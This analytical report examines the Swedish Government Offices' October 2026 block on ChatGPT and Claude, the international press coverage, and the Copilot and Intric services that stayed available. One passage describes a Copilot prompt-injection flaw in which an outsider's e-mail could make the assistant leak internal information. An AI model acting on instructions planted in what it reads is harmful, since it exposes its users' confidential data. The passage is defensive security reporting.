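| 24 Kanal | 26 October | Using unregulated platforms, or "shadow IT", can have consequences for Sweden's information security |
| InternetUA | 27 October | Using AI whose developers have no official agreement with the Offices can have "negative consequences for information security" |

Some of these changes are harmless, but "without an agreement", "unapproved" and "unregulated" mean different things. An employer can sign an agreement for a service and still not approve it for confidential files. The GDPR applies to personal data that a Swedish official types into ChatGPT, so the service is not unregulated. 24 Kanal also changed "our" information security, which meant one employer's, to Sweden's.

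TT's wording is the best guide to the official reason. TT, a Swedish news agency, was summarising a Swedish broadcast on the day it aired, and its wording matches the advice that IMY, the data protection authority, had given employers in 2025. It also provides a workable test, which is whether the Government Offices have an agreement with the supplier.

### What Ekot and other outlets added

TT credits Ekot with the survey of other authorities and the news that some staff would keep access to the two services through a special platform.

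Foreign reports from the following Monday and Tuesday contain several other details missing from TT's summary, including the platform's name, the earlier restriction on DeepSeek, the internal check of Copilot and the Transport Administration's review of its own staff. Most of these probably come from Ekot too, because Dolejš's article contains all four and the only Swedish report it links to is Ekot's. InternetUA has three of them and credits both Ekot and SVT, so SVT may have contributed some.

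According to Dolejš and InternetUA, the Government Offices refused to give details of the Copilot changes for security reasons. A press officer may therefore have answered at least one question from a journalist, although the intranet message may have included the same refusal.

Other outlets then explained why a missing agreement matters. Collins (2026) warned in the TechRadar article *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns* that sensitive information could end up in "unregulated AI platforms". PCWPlus.hu and 24 Kanal, which both name TechRadar as their source, give the fullest explanations. Both mention training on what users type, processing outside the EU, and too little control or oversight by the employer. 24 Kanal adds breaches of European data protection rules. These concerns are reasonable, but neither outlet quotes anyone at the Government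 Offices giving them as reasons.

Training on user data is the most plausible additional reason, because business agreements commonly rule it out, and Wettercrantz could easily have had this in mind. But it cannot be the whole reason, since an official who switches training off is still using the service without an agreement.

The argument about American data centres is weaker. If processing in the United States were the decisive problem, the Government Offices would need to explain why they chose an assistant from Microsoft, which is also subject to the CLOUD Act. Location may have been one consideration among several, since an agreement can require the supplier to store data within the EU. But the existence of an agreement distinguishes the approved service from the blocked ones more clearly than location does.

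24 Kanal's conclusion about the GDPR is right, but its explanation is doubtful. It attributes the breach to the transfer of data from Europe to American data centres, although the EU's adequacy decision often permits such transfers. The more basic problem is the lack of a data processing agreement, which would be a breach even if the data stayed in Europe.

Neither PCWPlus.hu nor 24 Kanal mentions the Secrecy Act, whose exception for IT suppliers does not cover public chatbots. The act is the Government Offices' best legal argument for the block, and Wettercrantz's phrase about services without an agreement fits it closely. But the phrase fits the GDPR and ordinary caution equally well, so the message may have had nothing to do with the act.

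### No reported leak

No outlet has reported a leak from the Government Offices through ChatGPT or Claude. TT does not mention one, and the foreign reports describe what could happen if staff entered sensitive information. Il Post comes closest, reporting that some employees had used services without agreements, but they may not have entered anything sensitive.

The reports that explain the word "problematic" in Collins's headline, including those by Dolejš and 24 Kanal, use it to describe what the Transport Administration found among its own employees, though the headline alone could give a different impression. HuffPost Greece also writes that the decision followed the administration's review. Even if it did, the Government Offices would have been acting on another authority's experience, not necessarily on a case of their own.

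The lack of a reported leak is only modestly reassuring. If an official had pasted page five of the invented EU memo into ChatGPT in September, there might be no visible damage, and the official would have good reason not to report it.

IMY may have evidence, because under the GDPR an authority that discovers a personal data breach normally has to notify IMY within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A journalist could ask IMY for any notifications from the Government Offices that mention chatbots, though IMY might black out parts of them. These notifications would cover a consular case that names a person, but not a tax proposal or negotiating position that contains no personal data, which is the sort of material the ministries have most reason to protect.

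### Whose computers

The block applies to the staff's *tjänstedatorer*, or work computers, according to TT. Il Post specifies the computers of the prime minister's staff and of the ministries. PCWPlus.hu states that the restriction affects only the workplace systems of the Government Offices, not the Swedish public or all state employees. HuffPost Greece was therefore wrong to describe the block as applying to employees of Sweden's public services in general.

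The block covers at most roughly the 4,848 people at the Government Offices. It could cover fewer, because that figure includes staff at missions abroad and staff of government committees, who investigate particular questions and often come from universities, courts or agencies. No outlet mentions either group. The block probably reaches them too if they use computers that the Government Offices manage centrally. An embassy official using a chatbot to summarise a confidential report is at least as great a concern as an official doing so in Stockholm.

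No source settles whether the block covers ministers and their political staff. TT refers to "the staff" and lists no exceptions. Press secretaries and political advisers work for the Government Offices and presumably use the same kind of computer as other officials, so they are very likely covered. It is less clear whether ministers are. The Government Offices' yearbook counts them among the people in service, but few people would call a minister "staff", and an IT department may find it hard to refuse a minister who asks for an exception.

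The question matters because Kristersson said in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT for second opinions. A photograph in Il Post shows him in Brussels as prime minister on 16 October 2026, ten days before the block. None of the reports states whether his computer was on the list or whether he had used ChatGPT on a work computer. If he used it on a private phone, the block would not have affected that use.

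Every account of the block refers only to computers, so it is also unclear whether the block covers phones and tablets that the employer provides. The Norwegian parliament named all three types of device when it banned DeepSeek in 2025. If the Swedish block leaves out work phones, an official could open a confidential attachment in their work e-mail and share it with the ChatGPT app in a few taps. The Government Offices can prevent this by controlling which apps staff may install, and they may have done so long before October.

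It is also unclear whether staff may use the services on devices that the filter does not reach. Ekot's headline, *Chat GPT och Claude förbjuder Regeringskansliet*, uses *förbjuder*, "forbids", while SVT and TT both wrote *spärra*, "block". Only a ban would apply to officials at home. TT's summary contains no rule about private devices and no penalty. The Government Offices may well have such a rule in their internal guidelines, but the wording of any such rule is not public.

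### Which versions and services

Euronews and PCWPlus.hu both specify the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude. "Browser version" probably means the ordinary public service, as opposed to the same models on the Intric platform. PCWPlus.hu uses the term this way when it reports that staff may not open the browser versions directly but that some can still reach the models through Intric. The term could also mean that OpenAI's and Anthropic's desktop apps still work, though TT's broader wording would include those apps in the block.

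In practice the difference may be small. Many employers do not let staff install programs on work computers without permission, and the Government Offices probably have such a rule because they handle sensitive material. If so, the browser was the only easy way for staff to use ChatGPT and Claude.

Only Il Post reports that the system redirects staff to Copilot when they try to open a blocked service. The other outlets, including TT, mention only that Copilot is available. The automatic redirection could be an error in translation from Swedish to Italian of an instruction to use Copilot instead. Staff may equally well see an error message or a notice with a link.

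The largest gap in the reports is whether the block covers other chatbots. Apart from DeepSeek, they name only ChatGPT and Claude, not Google's Gemini, the French Le Chat or any smaller service. If the Government Offices applied Wettercrantz's reason consistently, they would block every public chatbot for which they have no agreement. They may have done this already, with journalists naming only the two best-known examples, or they may have started with the services their staff used most. Starting with those services would reduce unapproved use quickly, but staff could still switch to another chatbot.

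Whether the Government Offices also blocked LeChat would help show why they blocked ChatGPT and Claude. Kristersson used LeChat alongside ChatGPT, and its developer, Mistral, is a European company. If LeChat stayed available without an agreement, the Government Offices probably either gave weight to where the supplier is based or had not yet dealt with LeChat. If they blocked it too, the missing agreement would look like the real reason.

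TT's report describes Copilot as one "among" the approved services but doesn't give a full list. The others could include translation and transcription tools, which officials need when they prepare for EU negotiations. PCWPlus.hu writes that the restriction is limited in scope "for now", but no outlet mentions an end date or a planned review.

The Government Offices might refuse to publish the full blocklist, as they refused to describe the changes to Copilot. That would do little to keep it secret, because anyone with a ministry computer could check in five minutes which chatbots still open, and officials are free to tell a journalist.

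## The services that stayed open: Microsoft Copilot and Intric

Copilot was already an approved service when the block began on 26 October 2026. Dolejš and InternetUA both reported that the Government Offices had reviewed it internally and then tightened its security. The Government Offices would not describe the changes.

The refusal makes some sense, because a list of disabled features would help an attacker work out which ones are still available. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the review dealt with the main risks. Microsoft's public manuals show which settings an administrator can change. The Government Offices could have stopped Copilot from sending text outside the EU at busy times, turned off Anthropic's models, limited web searches or cleaned up the access rights to their own files. Any of these would count as tightening, but some would protect page five of the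 invented EU memo much better than others.

The press reports do not describe the agreement with Microsoft either. A contract signed by a Swedish authority is normally an official document that anyone can ask to read, though the Government Offices could withhold parts of it. Until someone requests it, Microsoft's standard terms are the best guide to what the Government Offices bought.

### What Microsoft promises its customers

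Microsoft sells several products under the Copilot name. According to Microsoft, Copilot Chat works from the user's own context, while Microsoft 365 Copilot also uses Microsoft Graph, which connects it to the employer's e-mail, documents and calendars. It is unclear which of these two products ministry staff have.

The key document for both is the Data Protection Addendum, which Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* cite for the handling of customers' data. Under the addendum, Microsoft is a processor, so it handles prompts and answers on the employer's instructions. The employer has no equivalent agreement covering an official's private chatbot account.

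The employer still has to decide whether the service suits its work. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template for public bodies assessing Copilot's privacy risks. It explains how the product works, but customers have to add their own risk assessments, countermeasures and approvals. The Government Offices had to do this part themselves because Microsoft cannot know which of their documents contain sensitive information, such as the compromise a minister would accept.

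Microsoft also promises not to train foundation models, the large general models behind such services, on prompts, answers or the files that Copilot retrieves. It stores European customers' data inside what it calls the EU Data Boundary, which it introduced in three stages between January 2023 and February 2025. The boundary has exceptions, and Microsoft publishes a dated log of changes to them. In January 2026 it added Anthropic's models to the list of continuing transfers out of the EU. In April it added several Copilot products to the services that regularly send some data abroad.

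Copilot can use the organisation's material only if the user is allowed to open it. It follows the employer's data retention rules and sensitivity labels, such as "confidential". Microsoft says it logs the conversations and that the employer's IT administrators can search them. The controls depend on the subscription.

Copilot's web searches fall outside this arrangement. To answer a question about recent events, Copilot Chat can send a few words based on the prompt to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft does not link this query to the user's account or organisation. But an agreement between Microsoft and each individual user governs how Bing handles the data, and it makes Microsoft an independent controller, which decides for itself how to use the data within the law.

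Web search, a small part of the approved service, therefore works on much the same legal footing as a public chatbot. The risk is modest, since a query of a few words reveals far less than six pages of text. But a query about an unusual compromise in a current EU negotiation could still be informative. An administrator can turn web search off, though answers will then be less up to date.

### Private and business accounts

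OpenAI and Anthropic also sell agreements, but with a private account, the user chooses in the settings whether to allow training. Anthropic introduced this choice for private Claude users in the autumn of 2025. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and normally for 30 days if the user refuses.

The terms are different for business customers. Anthropic gives customers on the Team plan or higher, and companies that connect their own software to Claude, a data processing agreement and a contractual promise not to train on their text, according to the consultant's blog post *Claude, Anthropic, and the Microsoft Contract* on joselugo-website.pages.dev. OpenAI also signs data processing agreements with business customers, does not train on their data by default, and has offered some of them storage in Europe since 2025.

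| | Private ChatGPT or Claude | Business ChatGPT or Claude | Copilot with a work account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the terms | The official | The employer | The employer |
| Provider's role | Controller, which decides how to use the data | Processor, on the employer's instructions | Processor, except for web searches |
| Training on the text | Depends on the user's setting | No, unless the customer agrees | No training of foundation models |
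| Location | The provider's choice | European storage for some ChatGPT customers; Claude mainly in the US | Storage in the EU, with exceptions |
| Access to work files | What the user uploads or connects | Also sources the employer connects | In the fuller version, everything the user may open |
| Logs for the employer | None | On the larger plans | Yes |

The business versions of ChatGPT and Claude are much closer to Copilot than to the private accounts. The Government Offices could presumably get most of what Microsoft provides them by signing with OpenAI, and a good part of it by signing with Anthropic, whose main weakness would be location.

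The Government Offices may have chosen Copilot for convenience. An organisation that already uses Microsoft's office programs has the accounts, the access rights and probably much of the contract in place. Each additional supplier means another risk assessment and more terms to follow, and the GDPR does not require an employer to offer its staff a choice of chatbots. But convenience is a weaker argument than security, and the Government Offices have not publicly explained how they compared the suppliers.

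### Where the model reads the text

Even if the memo is stored in the EU, a model elsewhere may process it. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft introduced flex routing, which allows Copilot to send European customers' requests to models in the United States, Canada or Australia at times of peak demand.

Microsoft encrypts the data in transit and in storage, and still stores it in the EU, apart from limited pseudonymised data (in which codes replace names, for example). But the model can only process readable text, so page five would briefly be unencrypted on a server outside the EU.

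An administrator can refuse flex routing with one setting, which keeps all such processing inside the boundary even at busy times, but they have to know the setting exists. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) criticised the sudden introduction of flex routing and told administrators to check their settings first. Flex routing is on by default for eligible customers with accounts created after 25 March 2026. Microsoft refers customers with older accounts to its message centre.

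According to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, a blog post for administrators, the default for EU customers changed on 17 April, but large companies, schools and public bodies might have flex routing turned off from the start. The Government Offices may be among them. They could also have turned it off during their review, but no report gives the review's date, and if the review ended before April, it could not have covered the change.

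Microsoft has also announced a stricter option, processing Copilot requests within the customer's own country. Microsoft plans this for 15 countries but promises it only "under normal operations".

### Claude inside Copilot

Copilot runs largely on models from OpenAI, so summaries from Copilot and ChatGPT can come from closely related models. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models it uses for Copilot in its own cloud, Azure, so an official's text goes to Microsoft and not to OpenAI's public service, according to an earlier version of Microsoft's privacy page.

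Copilot can also use Claude. At first, customers had to opt in under Anthropic's own commercial terms and data processing agreement. In January 2026 Microsoft instead made Anthropic a subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles data under Microsoft's agreement with the customer. Microsoft leaves Anthropic's models off by default for customers in the EU and does not offer them in its government clouds. It has also excluded them from the EU Data Boundary. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm independent of the company, requests to Claude leave Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mainly in the United States. The firm thought Microsoft would probably bring Claude to its European data centres eventually, but saw no timetable.

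Microsoft has a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, which is on by default for European customers with accounts from after 25 March 2026. European customers with older accounts were to get Claude by default from 4 May, depending on capacity, unless an administrator changed the setting, according to a Microsoft notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. This processing also takes place outside the EU boundary.

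The default for Word is less clear. Microsoft planned to add Word to the same setting in the summer of 2026, but in another notice it described the option to choose Claude for editing Word documents as off by default in the EU. Microsoft keeps some preview models, which Anthropic handles under its own commercial terms, off everywhere until a customer asks for them.

On the morning of 26 October, an official who could no longer open Claude's website might therefore still have been able to use Claude in Excel, depending on the settings. The spreadsheet data would have gone to American servers, but under an agreement between Microsoft and the Government Offices. This fits the reason Wettercrantz gave for the block, which was about agreements. If the Government Offices also care about where the data goes, Anthropic's models in Copilot should have been among the first things they turned off.

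### Who made Intric

Citing Ekot, TT reported in Dagens PS that the Government Offices had developed the platform, but did not name it. Dolejš repeated the claim, this time about Intric.

Intric, a Stockholm company founded in 2021, announced in July that it had won a procurement, the first for its platform at the Government Offices. IT-Branschen's *Intric Wins Procurement with the Government Offices for Suverän AI Platform* reports that the contract runs for one year with an option for a second, and that Intric has about 80 customers, made up of municipalities, authorities and other organisations in the Nordic countries and Germany.

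Sundsvall, a municipality on the northern Swedish coast, helped create Intric and wanted AI tools that did not tie it to one supplier. A startup, Inoo Labs, won the tender together with a partner. It spent about a year and a half turning its early service into a full platform, while Sundsvall set the requirements. In November 2024, Sundsvalls kommun's *AI-plattformen Intric släppt som öppen källkod* (2024) announced that the source code was open for anyone to use.

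The public and commercial versions later separated. According to Sundsvalls kommun's *Eneo*, Sundsvall and neighbouring Ånge now develop the public version under the name Eneo, while Intric remains a commercial product that its supplier controls. The municipalities have a users' association independent of suppliers, and Sundsvalls kommun promised a fully open development plan in *Eneo* (2025).

The company's version is more convincing than TT's. Sundsvall has no stake in the Government Offices' contract, and its account of the product's history gives the ministries no role. A company that sells to public authorities would also take a strange risk by inventing a contract with the most prominent of them.

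TT's description may still be partly true. Customers use Intric to build assistants for particular tasks, and the Government Offices may have built several. A press officer who talked about "our platform" could easily have given a reporter the wrong impression. The ministries could also have developed a separate tool that later reports confused with Intric, but that would require more mistakes by more people.

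### How Intric can offer ChatGPT and Claude

An employer can load its own documents into Intric or connect other sources. When an official asks a question, an assistant can search that material for relevant passages and send them to a model along with the question. The employer chooses the model for each assistant. Eneo, Intric's sister platform, can also restrict use according to how sensitive the information is. An employer could, for example, allow an American model for published reports but only a local one for draft negotiating positions.

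According to Intric's July announcement, the platform runs on Swedish infrastructure without depending on foreign cloud services, and the Government Offices can use it both as a cloud service and as an installation on their own premises. This description is hard to reconcile with access to Claude, which the Government Offices cannot run themselves without its unpublished weights. If staff can reach Claude through Intric, their text has to leave the platform for a computer that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners operates.

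Both accounts can be right if the platform is Swedish but some of the models are not. Intric has told customers, roughly, that they could pick models from OpenAI or Anthropic for the best performance, or an open model such as Llama, from the American company Meta, to keep data where they wanted it. Sundsvall compromised by running models in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud so that it could use them on personal data.

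OpenAI differs slightly because it has published the weights of some models, which customers can run locally. These are not the models behind ChatGPT, though a journalist might well call them ChatGPT. The most isolated version of Intric, which has no connection to outside networks, could offer one of these models but not Claude.

The word "sovereign" in the company's announcement therefore does little to establish how the memo would be protected. An assistant using a local model could summarise page five without sending it to an American company, but with Claude the page would have to be sent, and its protection would depend on who had signed an agreement with Anthropic or its cloud partner and what that agreement allowed. The Government Offices have presumably dealt with this, since they blocked the websites over missing agreements, but no report describes the terms.

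It is also unclear who has access. TT and InternetUA wrote that some staff could continue to use the two services, whereas Dolejš referred to employees in general. In its announcement, Intric also referred to the Government Offices' employees, putting their number at about 5,100, but did not give a number of users. The most likely explanation for the difference is a gradual introduction, because the contract was less than four months old when the block began. The Government Offices may also have kept the stronger models for people with a particular need, such as programmers, or for those who had completed training.

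### American authorities and Swedish secrets

The most serious objection to Copilot is that Microsoft is an American company, so the CLOUD Act covers even the data it stores inside the EU Data Boundary.

Microsoft's response is mainly procedural. In its Data Protection Addendum, it promises to try to redirect an authority to the customer, and to tell the customer about a demand unless the law forbids it. These promises are useful against an overreaching prosecutor, but they cannot override an American court. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand over French public data without France's consent. He added that it had never happened.

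A ministry is probably more concerned about intelligence collection than criminal investigations. American intelligence law has also let agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each person, and a foreign government's negotiating position is an obvious target. Sweden is an American ally, but allies still negotiate against each other on trade.

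The objection also applies to ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers are American too. It favours a model on Swedish servers, which Intric advocates. Intric's chief executive, David Wallén, said that the Government Offices hold information unsuited to systems where "anyone other than the Swedish state has technical or legal control". If this standard applied to everything the ministries write, it would rule out Copilot, and arguably Intric's own cloud service too, because Intric is a private company. The Government Offices evidently do not apply it so broadly, since they kept Copilot.

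A more workable rule is to limit Copilot to certain kinds of information, as Canada did for its federal staff. The Government of Canada's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice* allows the browser chat for unclassified information only. Institutions must also switch on Microsoft's enterprise protection and let staff log in only with government accounts. The Government Offices may have a similar limit in their internal rules. If they do, page five should not go into Copilot at all, and the American objection is much weaker. Without one, an agreement with Microsoft gives such a document little protection.

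### Security flaws and files open to too many people

Copilot has had security problems of its own. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers at the security company Aim Security had found. An outsider could get the assistant to leak internal information by sending an e-mail, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. A year later, The AI Breakdown's *AI Weekly Briefing* (2026), a podcast, mentioned another critical security issue in Copilot, but its programme description gives no details.

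The first flaw was a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document or message as an instruction. Microsoft says it helps protect customers against such attacks. No supplier has a complete solution, and ChatGPT and Claude face the same problem. The damage depends on what the assistant can access. A public chatbot with no connected sources can leak only what the user has given it, while the fuller version of Copilot may have access to years of e-mail.

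Carelessness can have a similar result without an attacker. IMY, the data protection authority, warned in 2025 about assistants that search badly organised files. The Australian government had reached the same view after trialling Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* lists poor data security and information management among the problems that could give Copilot inappropriate access to sensitive material.

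Microsoft answers that Copilot follows the customer's own access rights. This is true, but it does not help if those rights are wrong. If the EU memo is in a folder that all staff can open, an official in another unit who asks Copilot about Sweden's position might get the compromise from page five. This could happen even if the official did not know the memo existed and nobody at the Ministry of Finance had pasted any of it into an AI service.

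The Government Offices could have dealt with this in their review by correcting access rights and labelling sensitive documents, though that is slow work in an organisation with eleven ministries and many old folders. They could also have avoided most of the problem by choosing Copilot Chat, which is less useful because it isn't connected to work files. Copilot Chat looks like the better starting point for an organisation with these secrets.

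### Depending on Microsoft

The block made Government Offices staff more dependent on Copilot, which is a practical problem whenever Copilot stops working. According to The AI Breakdown, Copilot failed four times in a month in the late spring of 2026, and Microsoft did not guarantee financial compensation for such failures. During an outage, an official with a deadline and no access to Intric has a strong reason to use a blocked service on a private phone.

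Dependence also gives the supplier power over the terms. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2026, Microsoft introduced flex routing and the new setting for Claude in Excel, both of which could send European customers' text abroad. Microsoft gave notice and let customers refuse, but they had to read and understand the notice and act in time. An authority that had approved Copilot in February would have had to revisit its assessment by May.

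Microsoft says adding Anthropic's models gives customers more choice. It makes them less dependent on OpenAI but just as dependent on Microsoft, which still controls the accounts, logs and settings.

Political decisions in Washington can also interrupt a service. In June 2026, according to The AI Breakdown, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone within three days of their launch. A Swedish customer using those models through Intric would have lost access too, but could have moved an assistant to another model without replacing the whole platform. This is an advantage over buying from one model company.

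The Swedish government wants more alternatives of this sort. In its May 2026 policy, whose English version is titled *A cloud policy for Sweden*, it welcomed Swedish and European cloud suppliers as a support for the country's independence, but still wanted the benefits of working with global partners. In February it had asked Kammarkollegiet, the agency that runs much of the state's central purchasing, to design a system that lets suppliers of digital services qualify once and stay available for later contracts. Intric, which had discussed procurement and digital sovereignty with a minister in March, approved.

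The European Commission has proposed a regulation on cloud and AI development. The Government Offices sent the proposal out for comment on 10 July 2026, two days after Intric announced its contract (Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om utveckling av moln* (2026)). Before the proposal, the Swedish government described one aim as giving member states access to cloud services under European control for work that needs especially high protection.

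None of this will replace Copilot quickly. The Government Offices' first year with Intric ends around the summer of 2027, when they will have to decide whether to use the option for a second year. If they let the contract lapse without another platform or new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the staff who still use ChatGPT and Claude will lose their approved access to both.

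## 24 October to December 2026: how the press reported the block and who responded

The TT text that Dagens PS published on 23 October is about seven sentences long, and TT attributed most of it to Ekot. By the following Tuesday, outlets in Greece, Turkey, Ukraine and Brazil had reported the story. The Brazilian version described the Government Offices' block as a ban covering all public computers in Sweden.

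### How the story left Sweden

Some foreign journalists used the Swedish broadcasters as sources. Dolejš and Jørgenrud both link to Ekot's article. InternetUA links to Ekot and SVT, although it took its text from another site, shtab.info.

Other outlets based their reports on the English-language technology press. PCWPlus.hu and 24 Kanal name TechRadar as their source. *Suécia bane ChatGPT e Claude em computadores do governo* (Rockweew, 2026), on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, is a rewrite of an Android Headlines article. Euronews probably spread the story further than any other single outlet, since its page links to versions in twelve other languages.

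Few of these writers are likely to have seen TT's cautious text on Dagens PS, because the site instructs search engines not to list that page. Other Swedish sites may have run the same text without that instruction.

The wording suggests that some outlets copied others. Euronews wrote that the ban covered "browser-based versions" of ChatGPT and Claude. The next day, HuffPost Greece wrote that staff could no longer use "the versions" of the two chatbots. *İsveç'te hükümet çalışanları yapay zeka araçları ChatGPT ve Claude'u kullanmayacak* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, also refers to "versions" of both. The word makes little sense without "browser-based", so both outlets probably shortened the Euronews report or a very similar one. They left out the only hint that staff might still be able to reach the same models another way. The Greek news site Enikos wrote "unapproved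 versions", which fits the official reason better.

The times on the articles are less helpful. PCWPlus.hu dates its article 9.18 on Monday morning, more than three hours before the time on the TechRadar article by Collins that it credits. Somebody must have updated one of the pages or entered a wrong time.

### One authority becomes a country

TT's headline names Regeringskansliet, which few Swedish readers would mistake for the whole state. Many foreign editors translated the name as "the Swedish government", which could be read as the whole state. The headline of Jørgenrud's article in Digi, a Norwegian technology newspaper, places the block "i departementene" (in the ministries). Translation was easier for Jørgenrud because the Norwegian word for ministries is almost the same as the Swedish one.

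Euronews described the scope of the block differently in its language editions. The web addresses of the translated versions, which normally follow the headline, contain "the Swedish government" in French, German, Spanish and Polish. The Portuguese address reads "Sweden blocks ChatGPT and Claude", and the Turkish one refers to the government banning them on public-sector computers.

| Outlet | Date | Who the block covers | Access through a separate platform |
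|---|---|---|---|
| Dagens PS (TT) | 23 October | Staff of the Government Offices | Some staff |
| Dolejš | 26 October | Staff of the Government Offices | Staff in general |
| PCWPlus.hu | 26 October | Staff of the Government Offices only | Some staff |
| Il Post | 26 October | Staff of the prime minister and the ministries | Not mentioned |
| 24 Kanal | 26 October | State institutions | A limited number |
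| Rockweew | 26 October | All public computers | A small share |
| InternetUA | 27 October | Staff of the Government Offices | Some staff |
| HuffPost Greece | 27 October | Staff of the public services | Mentioned, with no number |

The error is large, because the Swedish state has about sixty times as many employees as the Government Offices, and "all public computers" would also include those in the municipalities and regions. It is understandable, though, since Ekot had also found blocks at two other authorities, and three similar blocks can look like a national policy.

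Rockweew's article includes evidence against its own headline. Near the end, it reports that Sweden's debt collection agency is preparing its own rules, which the agency would not need if the ban covered every public computer.

24 Kanal's account differed from TT's on both the nature and the scope of the measure. It wrote that Swedish officials no longer had the right to use ChatGPT and Claude in their work, whereas TT reported only that staff could not access the services from their work computers. A ban on using them for work would also cover private phones. Ekot's headline also suggests such a ban, but nothing in TT's text does.

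24 Kanal and Rockweew both treat the earlier block on DeepSeek as a decision by Sweden and connect it with data protection. 24 Kanal says the country feared breaches of the GDPR. This could explain the block, for which InternetUA and Dolejš gave no reason, but neither 24 Kanal nor Rockweew cites a source. The concern would have applied equally to private ChatGPT accounts.

PCWPlus.hu, working from TechRadar, got the scope of the block right, though its headline misspelled Claude as "Calude". Il Post also got the scope right, with a headline that refers to staff computers and "some" AI services. Dolejš used the Swedish name from the start and explained it in brackets further down.

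### Where "problematic" came from

Collins's headline attributes the Swedish government's block on the chatbots to "problematic" security concerns, with "problematic" in quotation marks. TT's report contains no such word.

Dolejš, PCWPlus.hu and 24 Kanal all use the word about the Transport Administration's review. The most likely explanation is that the Swedish coverage did too, and that TechRadar's headline applied it to the ministries' reasons. Ekot or SVT could have used it about both, but nothing in the other reports suggests they did.

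PCWPlus.hu adds that some of the problematic cases involved employees who had mishandled the chatbots' answers. Dolejš mentions only what employees typed in. If PCWPlus.hu is right, part of the review concerned a problem that blocking confidential input would not solve, since officials can misuse Copilot's answers just as easily.

HuffPost Greece's article correctly places the check at the Transport Administration, but it describes problematic use of "these platforms", meaning ChatGPT and Claude, whereas Dolejš had referred to ten tools. Above the article is a summary that HuffPost labels as AI-generated and warns may contain mistakes. The summary is mostly accurate but omits the Transport Administration, which changes who appears to have been at fault. Anyone who read only the summary would understand that a check had found problematic use of the two chatbots for state work and that the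 authorities had responded with stricter procedures.

Rockweew went further, writing that "internal audits" had caught staff pasting confidential information into AI tools and that the risk of a leak abroad had led to the decision. The only audit it describes is the one at the Transport Administration, where it says employees now did this "frequently". TT's report mentions no audit at the ministries and no employee caught doing anything wrong. Rockweew also wrote that Swedish authorities had confirmed the decision over the weekend, but named no one who had done so. The article's photograph shows Peter Kyle, then a British minister, visiting Anthropic in San Francisco.

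### Copilot as "the only" approved assistant

TT wrote that the block should make staff use the approved services, "däribland" ("among them") Microsoft Copilot. In Dolejš's version, staff should use "above all" Copilot. Rockweew wrote that Copilot was the only AI assistant staff were allowed to use and that it had passed a complete security check.

The word "only" suggests that the Government Offices compared the services and found ChatGPT and Claude worse. None of these outlets reports that the Government Offices tested either of them. The review they describe was of Copilot, and Wettercrantz said the others were blocked because they lacked an agreement. The lack of an agreement does not show how well a service is protected, and the Government Offices could have refused a service on that ground without examining it.

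Rockweew's claim also conflicts with the rest of the article, which reports that some staff still use ChatGPT and Claude through Intric, so there is at least one other approved route.

Rockweew, citing SVT, says Copilot is different because, under formal agreements, technology companies neither store public employees' questions nor train future models on them. The claim about training matches what Microsoft promises, but the claim about storage does not fit Copilot, because Microsoft logs Copilot conversations. SVT may well have made a narrower claim that Android Headlines then broadened.

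### The exception for Intric

Most of the outlets mentioned, generally towards the end of their reports, that some staff could still use ChatGPT and Claude through a platform, but none put this in a headline. Il Post, though careful about the block's scope, left it out, so its readers could reasonably conclude that ministry staff had lost both services completely.

PCWPlus.hu correctly concluded from the exception for Intric that the Government Offices had not banned the models themselves. The Government Offices would hardly have let staff use Claude this way if they had thought the model itself was dangerous. Anadolu Ajansı reported that government employees would stop using versions of "the Claude model", which confuses the model with the website.

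Rockweew described Intric in more detail than most, but got an important part wrong. It said the platform runs entirely on servers in Sweden and keeps confidential queries away from foreign providers. This can be true of an open model installed locally, but hardly of Claude. An official who believed Rockweew might send page five of the invented EU memo to Claude through Intric and think it had never left the country.

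### Who responded

These reports contain very little debate. Wettercrantz is the only person TT, Dolejš, PCWPlus.hu, 24 Kanal, InternetUA or Rockweew quote or paraphrase by name, and Il Post attributes its explanation only to the government. None of the seven includes a comment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, a union, an independent security expert or any politician, including Prime Minister Kristersson, who had talked openly about using ChatGPT the year before.

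Readers therefore got the employer's reason unchallenged. It would have been especially useful to ask OpenAI or Anthropic whether the Government Offices had ever sought a business agreement. The block would look like the result of a failed negotiation if they had asked and found the company's terms unacceptable. If they had never asked, the lack of an agreement would be partly their own choice, and they would need to explain why they preferred Microsoft.

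The closest things to arguments for and against the block come from people who were discussing other subjects. Intric's chief executive called for Swedish state control over some information, which supports a block on foreign services but also helps sell Intric. The union representative Thomas Åding's point about time pressure in the Google Translate case is a reason not to rely on a block alone.

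Several outlets compared the block with restrictions abroad. PCWPlus.hu and 24 Kanal both mention an American government ban on DeepSeek. According to 24 Kanal, the American concerns were that Chinese authorities could access the company's servers and that the software might contain malicious code. These are objections to a particular supplier, and an agreement would do little to remove them, so the ban is a poor parallel to the block on ChatGPT and Claude. PCWPlus.hu also mentions limits on AI in New York's elementary schools, but says that the reasons differ.

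Rockweew's comparison with the European Parliament is closer. Rockweew reports that the Parliament switched off AI features on its work devices in early 2026 because it could not guarantee the security of the data. The Swedish ministries had the same worry, but they blocked two public websites and kept Microsoft's assistant.

Within Sweden, the Enforcement Authority was the next one likely to act. InternetUA still described it on 27 October as considering a block.

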